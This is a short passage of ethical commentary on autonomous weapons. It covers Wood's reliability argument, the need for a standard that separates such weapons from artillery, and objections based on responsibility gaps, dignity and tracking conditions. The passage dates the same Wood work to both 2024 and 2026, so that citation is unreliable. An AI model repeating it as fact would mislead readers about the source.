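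Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics are wrong to judge a weapon's reliability without considering the people who use it. That seems right, but considering them can also weaken the case for the weapon, because a hurried commander may send a reliable weapon to the wrong place. Wood's 2026 argument assumes that states act in good faith. That assumption is reasonable for asking whether anyone could use such a weapon responsibly, but a government deciding whether to permit or export one also has to consider careless and dishonest users.

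Critics need a standard that excludes these weapons without excluding artillery. Requiring a person to choose the specific target or place might work, with an exception for guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Critics who rely on the responsibility gap would also have to show that it arises with weapons armies are likely to buy, and more often than with ordinary weapons. Objections based on dignity or mercy don't need that evidence, because they would still apply even if someone were held responsible for every death.

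Critics who rely on the tracking and tracing conditions would also have to apply them to attacks that a person approves. A ban on loitering munitions over farmland would be hard to defend on those grounds if, like the Geneva text, it did not restrict attacks that a person approves in ten seconds.
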